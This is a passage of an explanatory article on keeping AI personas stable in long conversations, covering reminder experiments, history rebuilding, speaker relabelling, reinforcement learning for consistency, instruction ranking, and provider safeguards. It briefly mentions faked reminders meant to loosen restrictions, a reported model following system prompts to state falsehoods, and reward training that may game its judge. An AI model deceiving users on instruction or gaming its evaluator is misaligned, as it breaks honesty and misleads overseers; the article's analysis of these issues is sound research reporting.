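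## Reminders, training and other ways to keep a persona in place

A developer who wants an assigned persona to last can change the text the model reads, its internal computation, its training, or the product around it. Safety classifiers can block a harmful reply, but they don't help a persona like Marta stay gruff.

| Where the remedy acts | Examples | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Reminders, a reorganised history | Control of the prompt |
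| Computation | Split-softmax, activation capping | The weights, and software that can alter the computation |
| Training | Rewards for consistency, ranking of instructions | The weights, and the means to train them |
| Product | Notes on earlier warning signs, a switch to another model | Control of the whole service |

If Marta's publisher rents a closed model from another company, it can change the text and its own product but not the model's computation.

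### When to remind a model, and of what

Leins and colleagues designed the experiment in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* to separate the effect of a reminder's timing from that of its content. They ran 1,200 conversations, 25 for each combination of six conditions, four models and two versions of a student persona with ADHD, one with frequent symptoms and one with occasional symptoms. In each conversation, the student told a friend about the school day. After every four messages, the four models rated the student's latest replies on an 18-item clinical questionnaire, scored from 0 to 54.

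They compared three kinds of message with no intervention:

- **Restatement.** The student's full description again, word for word.
- **General reminder.** Two fixed sentences telling the model to remember its persona and reflect it naturally.
- **Tailored instruction.** Two to four new sentences from a separate monitor model, which compared the 18 latest ratings with the first ones and described what the student was underplaying or overplaying.

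The software sent the model restatements and general reminders either after messages 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the total score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. It sent tailored instructions only after such a shift. It removed each of these additions after one reply.

| Message | Timing | First score | Last score | Change per rating after message 8 | Slower than no intervention by |
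|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | |
| General reminder | Schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| General reminder | After a shift | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Restatement | Schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Restatement | After a shift | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction | After a shift | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

Giving reminders only after a shift worked no better overall than giving them on a schedule. It also took more reminders, with a median of four restatements or five general reminders per conversation, compared with three on the schedule. Restatements worked somewhat better than general reminders, which made no statistically significant difference for the student with occasional symptoms.

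The 87% figure covers only the period after message 8. By then the scores had fallen by roughly 5 to 8 points, going by the fitted slopes. Over the whole conversation, the student's score fell 19.9 points without intervention and 7.7 with tailored instructions, a 61% smaller drop. The monitor also worked from the same 18 items that the judges scored, so part of the gain may come from coaching the model on those items. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they can't credit the gain to tailoring alone because the monitor had more information than the fixed messages contained.

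Some of the decline may not be drift. The judges saw four messages at a time, only two of them from the student. A real student might mention many symptoms when first describing the day and few while discussing one piece of homework. The study did not include ratings of real human conversations, which would show how much decline to expect.

The benefit of a fixed message was brief. Scores rose by an average of 0.8 points between two ratings when a scheduled restatement came between them and fell by 5.2 points when none did, although the second figure includes the steep early fall. The restatement was in the student's context for only one of the two rated replies, and Leins and colleagues did not test leaving it there. The anchor in *ContextEcho*, by contrast, kept its effect for about a hundred messages.

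### Rebuilding the history before each reply

A reminder adds text to a history that may itself be causing the drift. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rhea*, reorganised the history instead. Their system puts lasting instructions, such as a word limit for every reply, in a separate store and copies them in full to the start of the context. It keeps the user's other messages as they are and compresses each of the model's replies into eight vectors. When a new message arrives, the system scores every earlier turn for similarity to it:

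- Above 0.8, the full text of the turn goes into the context.
- Between 0.5 and 0.8, the user's message goes in with the compressed reply.
- Below 0.5, the system leaves the turn out.

Hong and colleagues tested Rhea on Mistral 7B, an older open model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Rhea raised the quality score from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10 in conversations averaging more than 60 turns, but hardly changed it in two-turn conversations. The researchers also used tasks that Philippe Laban's team had split over several messages. On one set, the unmodified model scored 0.63 when it received the whole instruction at once and 0.05 when the instruction was split. With Rhea, it scored 0.51 on the split version.

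The system needed its separate store for instructions. On a test of instruction-following, the complete system scored 8.18 and the unmodified model 5.76, but the system without the store scored only 1.95. A rule to begin every reply with the letter O is unrelated to a question about sport, so the rule is dropped when the system searches for turns similar to the question. The same could happen to Marta's three-sentence limit in any system that keeps only what seems relevant to the current subject.

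Discarding all the model's earlier replies gave a score of 7.89, compared with 6.63 for keeping them all. Huang and colleagues also found that models sometimes do better without their own earlier replies. But a persona depends partly on those replies, and a system that removed Marta's would have to rely on her description alone.

Rebuilding the history can also interfere with newer models. Anthropic warns developers that editing earlier turns invalidates Claude Fable 5.1's saved reasoning.

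### Labels for conversations between two models

When two models talk to each other, a shared transcript can make it hard for a model to distinguish its own messages from the other's. Luo and Laban (2026) addressed this in *SPASM*, where one model played a client with an assigned persona and another gave advice. The system stored each message under its real speaker. Before every reply, it relabelled the history for the model about to write, marking that model's own messages as "self" and the other's as "partner". It kept the wording and order of the messages the same.

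Luo and Laban asked the client test questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and again at intervals. They turned the answers into embeddings and measured

drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

so that answers with the same meaning score close to zero. They tested 50 personas in three conversations each, with up to 20 messages per conversation. Relabelling lowered drift in concerns and emotions by 0.024 to 0.042 in all three models tested. It lowered drift in motivation by 0.031 in GPT-4o-mini but by less than 0.01 in the other two.

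The effect on echoing, in which a model adopts its partner's role, was much larger. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with ordinary labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels. The zero is slightly uncertain because the paper says in one place that humans checked every relabelled conversation and in another that they checked only those a judge model had flagged.

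Confusion over labels may be one reason the chatbots Li and colleagues studied began to follow each other's instructions. This remedy would help less in an ordinary chat, because the standard labels already match the roles of user and assistant.

### Rewarding a model for staying in character

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used training because prompts alone had not kept models in persona. Models playing patients, students and chat partners contradicted their persona descriptions even with a reminder at every step to stay in role. Simulated patients with depression tend to become cheerful within a few turns, which the researchers link to post-training that favours a helpful, upbeat manner.

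They defined three measures of consistency. In each, a judge model J compares two pieces of text and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not. P is the persona's description, and r₁ to r_T are the replies.

- **Prompt-to-line** is the share of replies that fit the description: (1/T) · Σ J(P, rₜ).
- **Line-to-line** is the share of replies, from the second onwards, that contradict no earlier reply: (1/(T − 1)) · Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), where the minimum runs over all earlier replies rᵢ.
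- **Q&A** uses a fixed set of questions about the persona. It is the share of answers, inferred from the conversation at each turn, that match the answers in the description.

Suppose Marta mentions two sons in her third reply and says in her seventh that she never had children. Her description doesn't mention children, so over ten replies her prompt-to-line score can still be 1. Her line-to-line score is 8/9, because one of the nine replies after the first contradicts an earlier one.

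Abdulhai and colleagues used the prompt-to-line judgement as the reward for reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B played the persona in full conversations with a fixed partner, and a larger Llama model scored each reply. Proximal policy optimisation then adjusted the 8B model's weights in small steps to make high-scoring replies more likely. The 8B model read the whole preceding conversation before each reply, so it could learn to stay consistent late in a conversation as well as at the start.

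Training raised prompt-to-line consistency by 58.5% for chat partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. It worked better than supervised training on example conversations and another method that learned from a fixed set of judged replies. Consistency stayed high in the longest conversations tested, which ran to 60 turns.

In earlier measurements, the untrained model scored 0.62 as a chat partner, 0.82 as a student and 0.66 as a patient. Gains of that size would bring it to about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90, close to the maximum. But training rewarded the same measure that the evaluation used, and a model can learn to score well with a judge without becoming more convincing to people. Human raters confirmed the improvement on only ten dialogues. The paper's text and tables also give different figures for how often the judge matched human ratings (77% and 80%), though both are higher than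 the agreement between pairs of people.

### Ranking instructions by source

Developers also train models to rank conflicting instructions by source, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. Wallace and colleagues proposed the basic order in 2024, with the system prompt ranked above the user and the user above tool output, according to *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026). To teach the ranking, developers write conversations in which a message contradicts a higher-ranking one and train the model to follow the higher-ranking message. Some datasets also contain compatible instructions, which should discourage the model from always ignoring users.

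*IHDec* (2026) applies the idea to long conversations and ranks the model's own earlier replies below everything the user has written. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels, from highest to lowest: the platform's rules, the developer's prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's messages and tool output. The model then has to keep ten pairs of levels in order. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a developer can't simply add a level to an existing model, because models learn a fixed set of role labels in training.

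Tests show that models often fail to apply the ranking. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that performance on the IHEval benchmark drops sharply when instructions conflict, and that stating the ranking in the prompt helps little. The table shows the percentage of correct responses that *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) reports for Qwen3 8B on the part of IHEval that involves tools.

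| Version of the model | Compatible instructions | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning before the answer | 72.2 | 4.4 |
| Reasoning | 84.0 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning, ranking stated in the prompt | 83.0 | 33.3 |
| After training on the ranking | 84.2 | 38.7 |

Reasoning accounted for most of the improvement. The training examples contained no tool output, so the last gain shows that the model could extend the ranking to a new kind of message. It still got more than 60% of the conflicts wrong. Such training can also help larger models. *Seeing Through Conflicts* cites a dataset that improved GPT-5-mini's performance on several tests with adversarial prompts.

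Ranking instructions by priority should help when a user or a web page tells the model to abandon its persona. It may help less with drift, because drift usually involves no conflicting instruction. In the experiments by Robinette and colleagues, Llama 3 70B imitated 49 replies that broke an instruction, although none of them told it to. A model could rank every instruction correctly and still copy the style of its past replies.

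### What providers do about long conversations

After reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. The training itself stays in place, but its influence on the replies weakens.

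OpenAI was already prompting people to take a break during very long sessions when it announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, plans to pass sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. The Decoder later reported that, according to OpenAI, an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further training to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge gradually. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. A model already over 95% reliable could not improve by half, so the two announcements must rely on different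 tests. Measured reliability in long conversations evidently depends heavily on which cases the company chooses.

OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. A separate model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. They add information that would otherwise be missing from the context, which gives the model a reason to be careful when a new conversation looks harmless by itself, but they don't hold the assistant's character steady.

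According to its system prompt of 18 January 2026 (*Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5*), Anthropic adds a "long_conversation_reminder" to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions. Claude should follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. The end of the context is a sensible place for it, because Chen and colleagues found that an example of a refusal was far more effective there than at the start.

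The reminder arrives inside the user's message, so a user could fake one. Anthropic therefore tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions, and warns it about tagged text that encourages it to act against its values. The published prompt doesn't include the reminder's wording, so outsiders can't readily test it as Leins and colleagues tested their own reminder. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that Anthropic leaves other parts of Claude's instructions unpublished too.

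### When the persona ought to change

Several of these methods treat any change as a fault. Luo and Laban's measure counts an anxious client who feels calmer after good advice as having drifted. Abdulhai and colleagues admit that their reward may penalise justified changes, and a simulated patient whom therapy never helps could earn a perfect score. The monitor that Leins and colleagues used steers the student back to its behaviour in the first four messages, even if the model played the student wrongly from the start.

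Rhea also has trouble when a user changes an instruction, because it adds lasting instructions to its store but has no step for removing them. If the novelist asks for French "from now on" and later asks for English, the system may place both requests at the start of the context. It may also store messages that were never lasting instructions, as about 38% of the messages its recogniser selected were not. Hong and colleagues accepted these errors because missing an instruction did much more damage in their simulations.

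Ranking instructions raises the question of who may end a persona. If the publisher's prompt tells the model never to stop being Marta, a novelist's request for plain advice about the real tides ranks lower. The publisher could write exceptions for such requests into the prompt. Obeying the system prompt can also conflict with honesty. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that, at least in some circumstances, Claude Mythos 5.1 followed system prompts asking it to state things it knew to be false more often than recent Claude models did.

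More text in the prompt can make a model less flexible. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt because its newest models did better with a shorter one. An Anthropic employee explained that examples tend to constrain these models, which can be more imaginative than the examples. A reminder that gives one example of Marta being rude might make her rude in the same way every time.

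Reminders can also interrupt a role or a working relationship. Anthropic leaves Claude to judge whether a reminder is relevant. If Claude wrongly applies one about its usual manner, a character like Marta may turn polite halfway through a scene. An article in UX Magazine says that Claude becomes critical, distant and suspicious once the reminders start, but it offers no data. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was telling users to go to sleep. One explanation it printed was that a nearly full context window encourages such closing phrases, but nobody has established the cause.

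Coldness matters most when the user is in distress. A person who has talked about grief for an hour may feel rejected if the next reply is a formal referral. Anthropic wants Claude to respond to thoughts of suicide with care and compassion while directing the person to human support. Under the January prompt, Claude should show the same care throughout a conversation and voice concerns openly, but not reflect negative feelings back in a way that amplifies them. These aims can conflict, since a reply that stops echoing someone's despair may seem less sympathetic.

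OpenAI tested whether its safety summaries made ordinary conversations worse and found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. But it designed the summaries for rare, high-risk situations, so a test on everyday chats can't show whether they make ChatGPT seem colder to someone in crisis.
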